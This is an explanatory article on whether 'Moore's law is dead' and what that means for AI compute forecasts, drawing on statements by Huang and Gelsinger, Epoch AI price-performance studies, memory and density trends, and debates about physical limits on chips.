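# "Moore's law is dead": the claim of a hardware slowdown in AI forecasting

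## What Moore's law says, and who has called it dead

"Moore's law is dead" is the claim that computer chips no longer improve at the pace the industry kept up for decades. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the term for improvements in cost and speed as well. The claim appears in AI forecasting because computing power is a large part of the cost of building an AI model, and some writers argue that AI progress will slow if chips stop improving.

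The best-known version came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, in September 2022. Nvidia had just announced its RTX 40-series graphics cards, which carry GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip on which developers also train and run most AI models. A PC World journalist asked Huang about complaints over prices. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO proclaims 'Moore's law is dead' over RTX 40-series GPU pricing*, Huang replied that Moore's law was dead, that its ability to double performance at constant cost every year and a half was "completely over", and that the idea of chips getting cheaper was "a story of the past". He cited the price of a 12-inch wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips.

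In the same answer, which also appears in Digital Trends' *Nvidia says falling GPU prices are 'a story of the past'*, Huang said that the new cards were "monumentally better" than cards at the same price a year or two before. So he claimed more performance per dollar while announcing the end of cheaper chips.

The specifications that PC Gamer printed support both halves, but on different cards. A card's peak arithmetic speed is roughly proportional to its number of processing cores times its clock speed. By that measure, the RTX 4090, at $1,599, was about twice as fast as the older RTX 3090 Ti, at $1,999, so a dollar bought about 2.6 times as much speed. This comparison favors the 4090 because the 3090 Ti was the most expensive card in its series. The larger RTX 4080 had 64% more peak speed than the RTX 3080 but cost 72% more, $1,199 against $699, so a dollar bought slightly less speed before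 adjusting for inflation. PC Gamer also points out that Nvidia had switched wafer manufacturers from Samsung to TSMC between the two series, so part of the jump in its wafer costs may reflect the change of supplier.

### What Moore observed and what Dennard scaling added

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component was lowest. Moore reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components. But bigger circuits are also more likely to be defective, and beyond some size the losses from defective chips exceed the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components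 per chip. Moore's line showed that number doubling every year, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Moore's law included cost from the start. In the passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore described "the complexity for minimum component costs" as doubling. Huang's complaint about wafer prices is therefore closer to the original law than it may seem to anyone who learned it as a rule about transistor counts.

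In 1975 the pace shifted to a doubling every two years, as Patterson (2017) notes in *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead*. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a thousandfold increase, doubling every eighteen months (the rate Huang used in 2022) gives about a hundredfold, and doubling every two years gives 32-fold. A trend can therefore fall well short of Huang's rate and still be consistent with Moore's two-year rate.

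More transistors do not by themselves make a chip faster. For about thirty years, transistor count and speed were linked by Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by a factor of *k*, and it can switch *k* times as often. The power a switching transistor draws is its capacitance times the voltage squared times the switching frequency, so power falls by a factor of *k*². The transistor's area falls by the same factor, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With *k* at about 1.4, each generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster without getting hotter.

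This stopped in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current at low voltages even when they are switched off, so engineers could not keep cutting the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor running *k* times faster draws as much power as the old one, but *k*² times as many fit in the same space, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to add cores that work in parallel. The extra cores did little for programs that proceed one step at a time, but they greatly sped up graphics and neural networks, whose arithmetic splits easily into thousands of simultaneous pieces.

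The names of chip generations don't show what is still improving. Manufacturers sell each generation, or process node, under a label such as "3nm". The label once matched a length on the chip, but in a "3nm" process the gates of neighbouring transistors are around 45 to 50 nanometres apart. Checking whether chips are getting denser requires counting transistors per square millimetre.

### Four readings of the slogan

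A person who says that Moore's law is dead may mean any of these:

- Transistor density has stopped rising: manufacturers can no longer fit more transistors into a square millimetre.
- Cost per transistor has stopped falling.
- Single chips have stopped getting faster.
- A dollar has stopped buying more computation. The usual measure is price-performance, meaning computing speed per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Speed here is in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a chip performs each second.

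Two identities show how they connect:

*price-performance = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor*

*transistors per dollar = density ÷ price per square millimetre of chip*

Any of these quantities can change while another stays the same. If density doubles but the price of a square millimetre of chip also doubles, cost per transistor doesn't change, which is the situation Huang's remark about wafers implies. Even if density and cost per transistor both stop improving, price-performance can still rise if designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. They can use circuits that perform only the operations AI needs, or number formats with fewer bits. Speed can also rise without price-performance, as with the RTX 4080, which was much faster than its predecessor but had roughly the same price-performance. A chip also gives more computation per dollar each time its price drops,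 even if its speed stays the same.

The readings are partly linked. If transistors per dollar and FLOP/s per transistor both stop growing, price-performance stops growing too, because it is their product. But evidence for only one of the first three readings cannot establish the fourth, which bears most directly on how much computing power an AI developer can afford.

### Huang, Gelsinger and what each was selling

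Huang's early versions of the claim took rising density for granted. Patterson, reporting from the Computex trade show in Taipei in 2017, called Huang the first head of a major semiconductor company to pronounce the law dead. Huang complained that the usual methods of speeding up each new generation of processors were failing to keep up with an expected 50% yearly increase in transistor density. That September he gave figures for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that were Intel's main business. PC Perspective's *Yet another obituary announcement for Moore's Law* (2017) quotes him as saying that CPU transistor counts had grown 50% a year and CPU performance only 10%. Over five years, those rates would give 7.6 times the transistors but 1.6 times the performance. This is the claim about single chips getting faster, applied only to a rival's product, and Thubron's *Nvidia boss* reports that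 Huang also predicted that GPUs would soon replace CPUs. By 2022 Huang was basing his claim on cost instead.

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive at the time, answered within about a week. Intel's own account of his keynote, *2022 Intel Innovation Live Blog Day 1* (Schultz, 2022), reports that he declared the law "alive and well". A few minutes later, he told the audience that gamers had been losing out on prices and offered them an Intel graphics card from $329.

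The two men could both be correct because they were talking about different quantities, although Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* said they could not. A year earlier, the chip analyst Linley Gwennap had asked Gelsinger whether he meant density, transistors per dollar, or something else. Gelsinger replied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Pat Gelsinger on 'Super Moore's Law,' Making Multi-Billion Dollar Bets*, that he meant a doubling of the transistors in a package of standard size, a definition that does not involve price. A package can hold several pieces of silicon side by side or stacked, so its transistor count can grow faster than density does. In the same answer, Gelsinger conceded that density alone would not double every two years.

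Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* describes a later talk at MIT in which Gelsinger conceded that the doubling now took "closer to every three years". That rate gives a tenfold increase in a decade, compared with 32-fold at Moore's 1975 rate. He added that a modern chip factory cost about $20 billion, up from $10 billion seven or eight years before. He still expected packages with a trillion transistors by 2030, up from about 100 billion in the largest at the time, which would require doubling roughly every two years. By his own figures, packaging would have to make up for the slower improvement in process technology.

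Huang has kept repeating the claim, but his definition of the law has changed. In Washington in October 2025, he treated it as a doubling of price-performance every two years, according to Bellamkonda (2025), *The Death of Moore's Law and the Birth of the AI Factory*. At Nvidia's main conference in March 2026, he said the law had "run out of steam" (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). He made the claim most recently at the company's Berlin conference on 21 October 2026. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026), reported that he said Moore's law had basically reached its end, so engineers had to design chips, systems, system software and algorithms together. The English wording is uncertain because it is a translation of a paraphrase. The Associated Press report, McHugh (2026), *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, covers the new products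 but not the remark. The remark does match what Huang said in March.

Both men had a commercial interest in their claims. If Moore's law was dead, Nvidia could justify higher prices for graphics cards and argue that customers should buy whole systems from it, with networking and software included. Gelsinger was spending tens of billions of dollars on new Intel factories and looking for outside customers to fill them, so it helped him to say the law was alive. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO justifies GeForce RTX 40-series price hike with Moore's Law* objected that Nvidia had sold the previous series at much more reasonable prices without going bankrupt. That is a fair point about profit margins, but it doesn't settle whether transistors had stopped getting cheaper to make, because a seller can raise its margin while its costs are also rising.

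A speaker with an interest of this kind would probably make the claim whether or not it were true. The bare assertion therefore deserves little weight, though this is no reason to believe the opposite. Measurements, such as those the research group Epoch AI has made of AI chips, are better evidence. Admissions that go against the speaker's interest also deserve more credit. The best example here is Gelsinger's statement that doubling takes three years, because as head of Intel he had every reason to say two.

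### Huang's law

Huang has declared Moore's law dead, but he has also promoted a faster law for GPUs. He used to speak of a "Hyper Moore's Law", according to APH Networks' *Nvidia's CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead*, and in 2018 he put the gain at 25-fold in five years, or a doubling about every 13 months. Moore's two-year doubling would give less than sixfold over the same period. Commentators have since called the faster trend Huang's law.

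The two views are consistent because Huang credits the transistors with only a small part of the gain. In the March 2026 speech he estimated that Moore's law would have made Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system about one and a half times as good as the preceding Hopper generation. He claimed the actual gain was 35 times, measured in AI output per watt. The rest came from linking 72 GPUs into one machine, a four-bit number format and new software. He said software alone had raised the output of one unchanged system about sevenfold. The 35-fold figure compares whole systems, not chips, and applies at the response speed where Huang expects AI companies to earn most of their money, so it is not a general speed-up.

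The transcript also contains figures that allow a rough check of Huang's law over ten years. Nvidia's first machine for deep learning, in 2016, had eight GPUs and a speed of 170 trillion FLOP/s. The Vera Rubin rack of 2026 has 72 GPUs and a speed of 3.6 million trillion FLOP/s. Speed per GPU therefore rose about 2,350-fold, compared with 625-fold under Huang's law and 32-fold under a two-year doubling. Part of the increase comes from counting operations on 4-bit numbers in 2026 instead of 16-bit numbers in 2016, which would account for a factor of four if each halving of the bits doubled the speed. A Rubin GPU also has two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the 2016 GPU had one. Neither figure includes a price, so they can't be used to work out how much more computation a dollar buys.

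## How much computing a dollar buys on AI chips

Combining the identities for price-performance and transistors per dollar gives three factors:

*FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per mm² × FLOP/s per transistor × mm² of chip per dollar*

The third factor depends on the seller's profit margin as well as on what a wafer costs.

In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, one participant roughly estimated yearly growth in all three. Density had been growing about 1.25-fold a year and FLOP/s per transistor, for a fixed number format, about 1.1-fold. The third figure, also 1.1-fold, was a forecast for the years to 2045, for which the participant assumed a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrank and a fall in manufacturing costs of about 5% a year.

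If density grows 1.25-fold a year, it doubles every 3.1 years, much slower than the two years of Moore's law. But the three factors together improve price-performance about 1.5-fold a year, so it doubles every 1.7 years. The same participant expected density growth to slow to between 1.1-fold and 1.2-fold a year. If the other factors stayed the same, price-performance would double every 2.1 years with density growing 1.15-fold a year, and every 3.6 years with no density growth.

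The third factor is the least certain. Nesov (2025), in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, doubted that chip area would get cheaper, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. Huang made a similar complaint about wafer prices in 2022. Nesov also estimated that chip sellers' margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would give a one-time gain of at most 2.5-fold. At their past rates, the first two factors alone would double price-performance every 2.2 years.

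### The early case for a slowdown

The first careful checks supported the slogan. Grace (2017), writing for the research project AI Impacts, used the theoretical GPU speeds listed on Wikipedia and benchmark records from the company Passmark. Both suggested that computing now took about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, compared with about four years over the previous couple of decades. At those rates, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 3.6 years instead of every 1.2. Grace called the data "a real mess". She also noticed that computing was often already cheaper than the older trends predicted. That is odd if progress had slowed, and it may mean that the old and new records measured different things.

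Two years later Asya Bergal, also at AI Impacts, found a doubling time of 4.4 years for GPU price-performance on 32-bit numbers. The same analysis found 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers and 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Depending on the operation, it could support the claim that GPUs were improving at less than half the pace of Moore's law or slightly faster than it. Epoch AI, which compared these estimates in 2022, distrusted the 1.8-year figure because it was based on only nine data points.

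Epoch's study covered 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It found that peak speed per dollar, measured on 32-bit numbers, doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. That almost matched the 2.5 years that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI timelines. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers had used for notable machine-learning models, and 2.95 years for the best value GPU in each month.

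Epoch suspected that part of the faster trend in machine learning came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time, so it preferred the 2.5-year figure. The interval for the machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes that figure. Measuring performance with 16-bit numbers made little difference, giving 2.30 years for the 91 GPUs with the necessary data.

The study also described Huang's law as "strongly overstated". Ignoring price, speed doubled every 2.31 years across all the GPUs and every 2.00 years for those used in machine learning, about half the pace Huang's law requires. However, these speeds are for calculations on 32-bit numbers, while Huang's figures include gains from shorter number formats and specialized circuits.

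In 2023 Epoch found that the price-performance of machine-learning hardware doubled every 2.1 years after inflation, or grew about 39% a year. Nesov checked this rate against whole training systems, including servers, networking and buildings. A system of 100,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, cost about $45,000 per chip. The H100's successor, the GB200, cost about $55,000 per chip in a complete system but was 2.5 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. If two years separate the systems, price-performance rose about 42% a year. This estimate compares only two systems, and a gap of two and a half years would lower it to 33%.

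### Matrix units and number formats

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices rose almost 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling about every two years. On 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains were slightly larger.

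Much of the 16-bit gain came from two changes in chip design. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs, which had previously gained no speed from using it. In 2017 it added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary core performs one multiply-add per clock cycle. Each of the first matrix units performed 64 per cycle, multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third. The computation in neural networks consists largely of such multiplications. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

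*The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a LessWrong review of earlier hardware predictions, argues that AI chips gained so much from devoting transistors to grids of this kind that the effect of smaller transistors is hard to pick out. These gains come from the second factor, FLOP/s per transistor, which can grow much faster than 1.1-fold for a few years.

Shorter number formats have a similar effect. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, since the circuits and the data both shrink. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, and say this mixing makes its growth rate nearly double theirs. Formats can't keep shrinking at that rate, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

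### What buyers got between 2023 and 2025

The studies above mostly treat each chip model as one data point, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. Epoch AI took a different approach in 2026 and measured what buyers' money bought in each quarter:

*performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)*

The calculations cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 trillion. Its TPP is the same if it runs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so halving the bits raises TPP only if the speed more than doubles. Epoch put the H100's price at $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 0.6 trillion bit-operations per second.

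By this measure, price-performance grew about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than Moore's two-year pace.

The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, and those six quarters alone would have been good reason to think Huang was right about prices. Then most of the spending moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. By the last quarter of 2025, the two chips accounted for 79% of the spending in Epoch's data.

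Three years is a short period to measure a trend that moves in jumps, and this one contains only one large jump. The 90% interval reflects the scatter of twelve quarterly figures around a line, but doesn't cover the risk that the next jump will be smaller or come later. The growth rate also depends on how it is calculated. Average performance per dollar rose from about 0.56 trillion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second between the first quarter and the last, or about 40% a year, which means doubling about every two years. The fitted line is steeper because the average dipped during 2023, as buyers moved their spending to the H100.

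### How the starting point changes the answer

Epoch also compared the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. That amounts to doubling every 1.7 years over nine years, the same as the fitted trend for 2023 to 2025.

But the P100 came out a year before Nvidia added matrix units. In 2017, Nvidia's best data-center GPU had them and AMD's did not, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's was 5.1 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. That ratio is only a rough estimate of what matrix units contributed, because the two chips differed in other ways too. Dividing the total gain since the P100 by 5.1 leaves a gain of about sevenfold over nine years, or a doubling every 3.1 years. By this estimate, matrix units, which Nvidia could add only once, account for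 more than two of the five doublings since the P100.

The A100, released in 2020, already had matrix units, so starting from it avoids this problem. Epoch's table sets the H100 at its 2025 price to 1.00. On that scale, the A100 is at 0.63 in early 2023 and the GB300 is at 2.33 in late 2025. That is a 3.7-fold gain over the five years between their releases, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The A100 figure is slightly too high, because Epoch used one dollar price for the chip throughout and adjusted it only for inflation after 2023. Consumer prices had already risen about 16% between 2020 and then, and including that rise would shorten the doubling time to about 2.4 years.

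The GB300's score also depends on the precision used. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the closely related B300 at 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Because the 4-bit speed is about three times the 8-bit speed, rather than twice, the chip's TPP is 56,000 trillion at 4 bits and 36,000 trillion at 8. Epoch's 200-fold gain over the P100 fits the 4-bit figure much better. At 8 bits the GB300 would score about 1.5 in the table, less than the older GB200's 1.76. For a developer who needs 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 would then be the best Nvidia chip of 2025, and the doubling time since the A100 would be 3.4 years.

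| Comparison | Gain per dollar | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to GB300 | 37× | 9 | 1.7 years |
| P100 to GB300, without the gain from matrix units | about 7× | 9 | 3.1 years |
| A100 to GB300 | 3.7× | 5 | 2.6 years |
| A100 to the best Nvidia chip for 8-bit work | 2.8× | 5 | 3.4 years |

These comparisons show that the fastest doubling times include gains that chipmakers cannot repeat in the same form. None of them shows that price-performance has stopped improving, and the last two are hard to reconcile with the AI researcher Tim Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked in 2018.

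Opinions differ on how much to discount those gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a trend should include matrix operations because AI developers use them, and that studies which separate them understate progress. Nesov is wary of discounting any factor as one-time, because much of Moore's law probably consists of such factors. The full gain is the right number for describing the past, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that engineers will find something as valuable as matrix units about once a decade. They may, but a doubling time of around 2.5 years is safer to extrapolate than one of 1.7 years.

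### What peak speed per dollar leaves out

All of these measurements use the speeds that manufacturers list on specification sheets. Chips rarely reach these speeds, and the shortfall depends on the software, the model and the connections between chips. Epoch's prices cover the chip or module but not the server, network, building or electricity.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than the trend. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so Epoch used its sale prices, which include a large profit. Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips for their own data centers, so Epoch used what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 in the table and the GB300 only 2.33. An outside buyer would see a smaller difference. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports tests in which the newer TPUv7, which Google does sell to outside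 customers, gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The tests measured the speed achieved on one particular model with 8-bit numbers, which is more informative for a buyer than a specification sheet.

Memory is the largest omission from measures of arithmetic per dollar. To produce each token, or piece of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory capacity a dollar buys grew only 9% a year, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data, about 8%. At those rates, capacity per dollar doubles in about eight years and bandwidth per dollar in about nine. For a task that depends entirely on bandwidth, "Moore's law is dead" is much closer to the truth than the growth in arithmetic per dollar suggests.

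### Epoch's index of inference performance

Inference, or running a finished model, depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, since operators split large models across many chips. Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture this. The index's unit is one GB300's worth of inference, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication to the usual comparison of FLOP/s.

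The index shows more progress than FLOP/s does, despite the slow growth of memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the index exists because inference can improve much more than raw speed does.

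The index does not include prices, and total capacity grows whenever companies buy more chips, so the 4.6-fold figure does not directly measure what a dollar buys. But it suggests that FLOP/s per dollar understates the recent gains for people who run AI agents. The same adjustment may not apply to training, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busier.

Chip companies' own figures for inference are far higher. Nvidia claims that GB300 systems produce a token at up to 35 times lower cost than its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, while Epoch's table puts the GB300 at only 2.3 times the H100. As with Huang's 35-fold figure for Grace Blackwell, most of the difference comes from outside the chip. The gain also depends heavily on operating conditions, so a company can report almost any gain up to the maximum by choosing which conditions to compare. In one benchmark of Nvidia's newest system,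 described by Nexithon Technologies, the machine produced about 49,000 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and about 800 with five, though each user got their answer five times faster with five.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch's price-performance series ends with 2025 because its later sales estimates are incomplete, so it can't yet show whether the trend changed this year. There are signs of upward pressure on prices. Writing for Nvidia in *More Performance From Every Byte*, Elmeleegy (2026) reports that memory supply is tightening and prices are rising, and expects this to continue in the near term. Nvidia was using the shortage to promote its memory-saving designs, but it has little reason to invent a shortage that raises its costs.

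Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* also predicts that a shortage of computing power will make access to the best models more expensive. This prediction is about what AI companies charge for their services, which can rise even as chips become better value if demand grows faster than supply.

Chips would have to cost about 50% more than they otherwise would to cancel a year's improvement at Epoch's 49% rate. Memory is only part of that cost. If it made up a third of a chip's price, memory prices alone would have to rise to about two and a half times their earlier level to have that effect.

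Newer chips can offset higher memory prices. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, and that their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful. Elmeleegy claims that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system does up to 30 times as much agent work per dollar as the GB300's generation, with only 3% more memory per GPU. That is the seller's best case, but even a small fraction of that gain would outweigh a moderate rise in memory prices. A slowdown in 2026 is possible, particularly for buyers who need a lot of memory, but no measurement so far shows one.

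## Physical limits and predictions that chips will stop improving

Steady improvement in past chips doesn't rule out a sudden stop. Transistors are made of atoms, so engineers can't shrink them forever. The strongest arguments for the slogan are based on estimates of when the shrinking must end and how fast chips will be by then.

### Epoch AI's plateau model

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs of the current type will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Those speeds are for 32-bit numbers and exclude matrix units.

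The researchers first looked for what makes a GPU fast. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they narrowed 21 candidate features to two, transistor size and the number of cores. On a logarithmic scale, the number of cores alone accounted for 94% of the variation in speed, and transistor size alone for 51%. These shares overlap because smaller transistors leave room for more cores.

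They then extended both trends until each hit a limit. Published estimates of the smallest workable transistor ranged from about 0.7 to 3 nanometres, and the researchers used a spread of values with a median of 1.5. They describe 0.7 nanometres as roughly the size of a silicon atom, though it is closer to the width of three. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest number of transistors per core was 600,000 for any GPU in the data and about 2.4 million for those used for machine learning. The researchers set the limit between those figures. In each of their 1,000 simulations, performance growth therefore slows when one trend reaches its limit and stops when the other does, at median dates of 2030 and 2033.

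The flat line follows from the model's assumption that progress has only two sources, both of which run out. The data determine only when speed stops rising and at what level.

The date of the plateau is uncertain because the researchers measured transistor size by the names of process nodes. Those names had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor fairly well, but the dataset had few GPUs with the fin-shaped transistors that newer chips use. The forecast also assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years. If shrinking slows, the plateau will come later, but progress until then will also be slower.

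By 2026 the fastest chips had passed the bottom of the predicted range. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card has 21,760 cores, each of which can do a multiply-add (two operations) about 2.4 billion times a second, for a total of 105 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU at 130 trillion, and the top of the range is almost eight times that. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed doubled about every 1.7 years. At that rate GPUs would reach the top around 2031, so the forecast could still turn out to be right.

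However, those terms have little to do with AI. The H100 already reaches the top of the range on 16-bit numbers when it uses its matrix units, and a Rubin GPU performs about 50 times as many operations on 4-bit numbers. The model also does not separately account for packages that hold several pieces of silicon, like Rubin's. A plateau in 32-bit speed would matter for AI mainly as a sign that the transistor budget had stopped growing.

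The study also converts its ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This range seems to be per chip, not per dollar, since a chip running at 100 trillion FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations. For a $2,000 chip, the figure per dollar would be 2,000 times lower. A forecaster who copied the published range would greatly overestimate how much computing a dollar could buy.

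### Veedrac's case for more room

The 2022 edition of the chip industry's own forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), predicted that the shrinking of basic dimensions would "slow down and saturate around 2028", as Epoch AI quotes it. In 2021, the LessWrong writer Veedrac argued that neither the roadmap nor Huang's statements were good reasons to expect AI progress to stall.

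Veedrac noted that transistor density on the leading process had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century. Predictions that the doubling would stop were already an industry joke around 2000, and density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. But Veedrac didn't assume the trend would continue, since Dennard scaling had also looked dependable until it ended abruptly.

The roadmap's end point also left a lot of room for improvement, since it implied a density in 2028 about 20 times that of Nvidia's GPUs in 2021. After that, manufacturers could stack transistors in layers. Veedrac imagined a block 4 millimetres thick with 100 layers of logic and noted that Intel already sold flash memory with 144 layers. The comparison with flash is encouraging but imperfect, because the transistors in a processor switch constantly and heat has to be removed from the inner layers. Veedrac proposed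 doing this with cooling channels through the stack. If all this failed, buyers could still spend far more on chips than they did in 2021.

Four years later, Veedrac reviewed these predictions. Spending had grown enormously, as predicted, but the densest chips on sale had become only about 35% denser, thanks to TSMC's 3nm generation. The old trend would have tripled density. The timing was a little unfair, because TSMC was already making 2nm chips that were not yet on sale. But even a further 35% from that generation would bring the total gain to only 1.8-fold.

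This slowdown has affected AI chips less because they use older manufacturing processes than the most advanced phone chips. Nvidia used a 4nm process for its Blackwell GPUs and moved to 3nm with Rubin in 2026, which raised density about 1.4-fold. Apple had been selling phones with 3nm chips since 2023. GPUs are therefore still benefiting from improvements that reached phones years ago, and a slowdown at the leading edge will take a few years to affect them fully.

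### Why memory has stopped shrinking

The worst result in Veedrac's review was for SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. TSMC and Intel both say their newest processes raise SRAM density by just under 20%, after a long period of little improvement. Veedrac admitted underestimating how much this would matter.

Suppose half of a chip's area is SRAM and half is logic, and a new process doubles logic density but increases SRAM density by only 20%. The logic then takes up 25% of the original chip's area and the SRAM about 42%. The same design fits in two-thirds of the space, so overall density rises 1.5-fold instead of doubling. As logic keeps shrinking faster than SRAM, SRAM takes up a larger share of each chip and further limits the gain in overall density.

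DRAM, the larger and cheaper memory outside the processor, became hard to shrink earlier. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge must be large enough for the chip to detect at the far end of a wire. A capacitor holds charge in proportion to its surface area, so a cell with a smaller footprint needs a taller capacitor. By 2021 engineers expected to need capacitors about 100 times as tall as they were wide. DRAM density now doubles roughly once a decade.

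That was still more than Veedrac had expected, and manufacturers plan to make DRAM with the cells themselves stacked in layers. For now, AI chips get more memory mostly by using taller stacks of ordinary DRAM chips, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This gets around the limit on density, but each extra layer adds the cost of another chip.

The roadmap has slipped as well. In 2021 it projected that manufacturers would reach a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one wire to the next) in 2028, seven years later. In 2025 it projected 2033, eight years later. The roadmap attributes the delay to other methods that have made shrinking less urgent. For example, moving the power supply wires to the back of the chip reduces the area of each circuit without making any of its parts smaller.

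Veedrac left open whether the delay means that shrinking has reached a limit or that engineers keep finding easier ways to improve chips. Both can be true, since engineers turn to the alternatives partly because shrinking has become so hard. A buyer benefits from a smaller circuit however the designer achieved it. But the density figures include these methods, and they still show a gain of only 35% in four years. On density, the evidence favors those who say Moore's law is dead, or at least has slowed severely.

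### Energy as the tighter limit

Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, thought in 2021 that this debate was about the wrong limit because GPUs already had more transistors than they could power at once. Without Dennard scaling, extra transistors produce extra heat, and a chip that can't get rid of it has to leave part of its circuitry, known as dark silicon, switched off at any moment.

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Sending a bit along a wire on a chip takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, so fetching an 8-bit number from one centimetre away takes about 8 × 10⁻¹² joules. A chip that fetched 100 trillion such numbers every second would use 800 watts before it did any arithmetic. Smaller transistors barely help, because the energy depends on the length of the wire. GPUs save most of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it.

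Veedrac replied that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed. Halving the power of a top desktop card reduces its performance only a little, which is why Nvidia can put the same silicon in laptops. With more transistors, a designer could run each one more slowly and get more work from the same power. Veedrac agreed that the gains from this were limited. Nvidia has also raised its chips' power limits. Its A100 drew 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version, while its best data-center GPUs of 2025 draw more than 1,000 watts and use liquid cooling. Higher power limits make dark silicon less of a problem but put more demand on the electricity supply.

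Cannell also gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected about a twofold gain from better transistors and a fivefold gain from matrix units that work on numbers with fewer bits.

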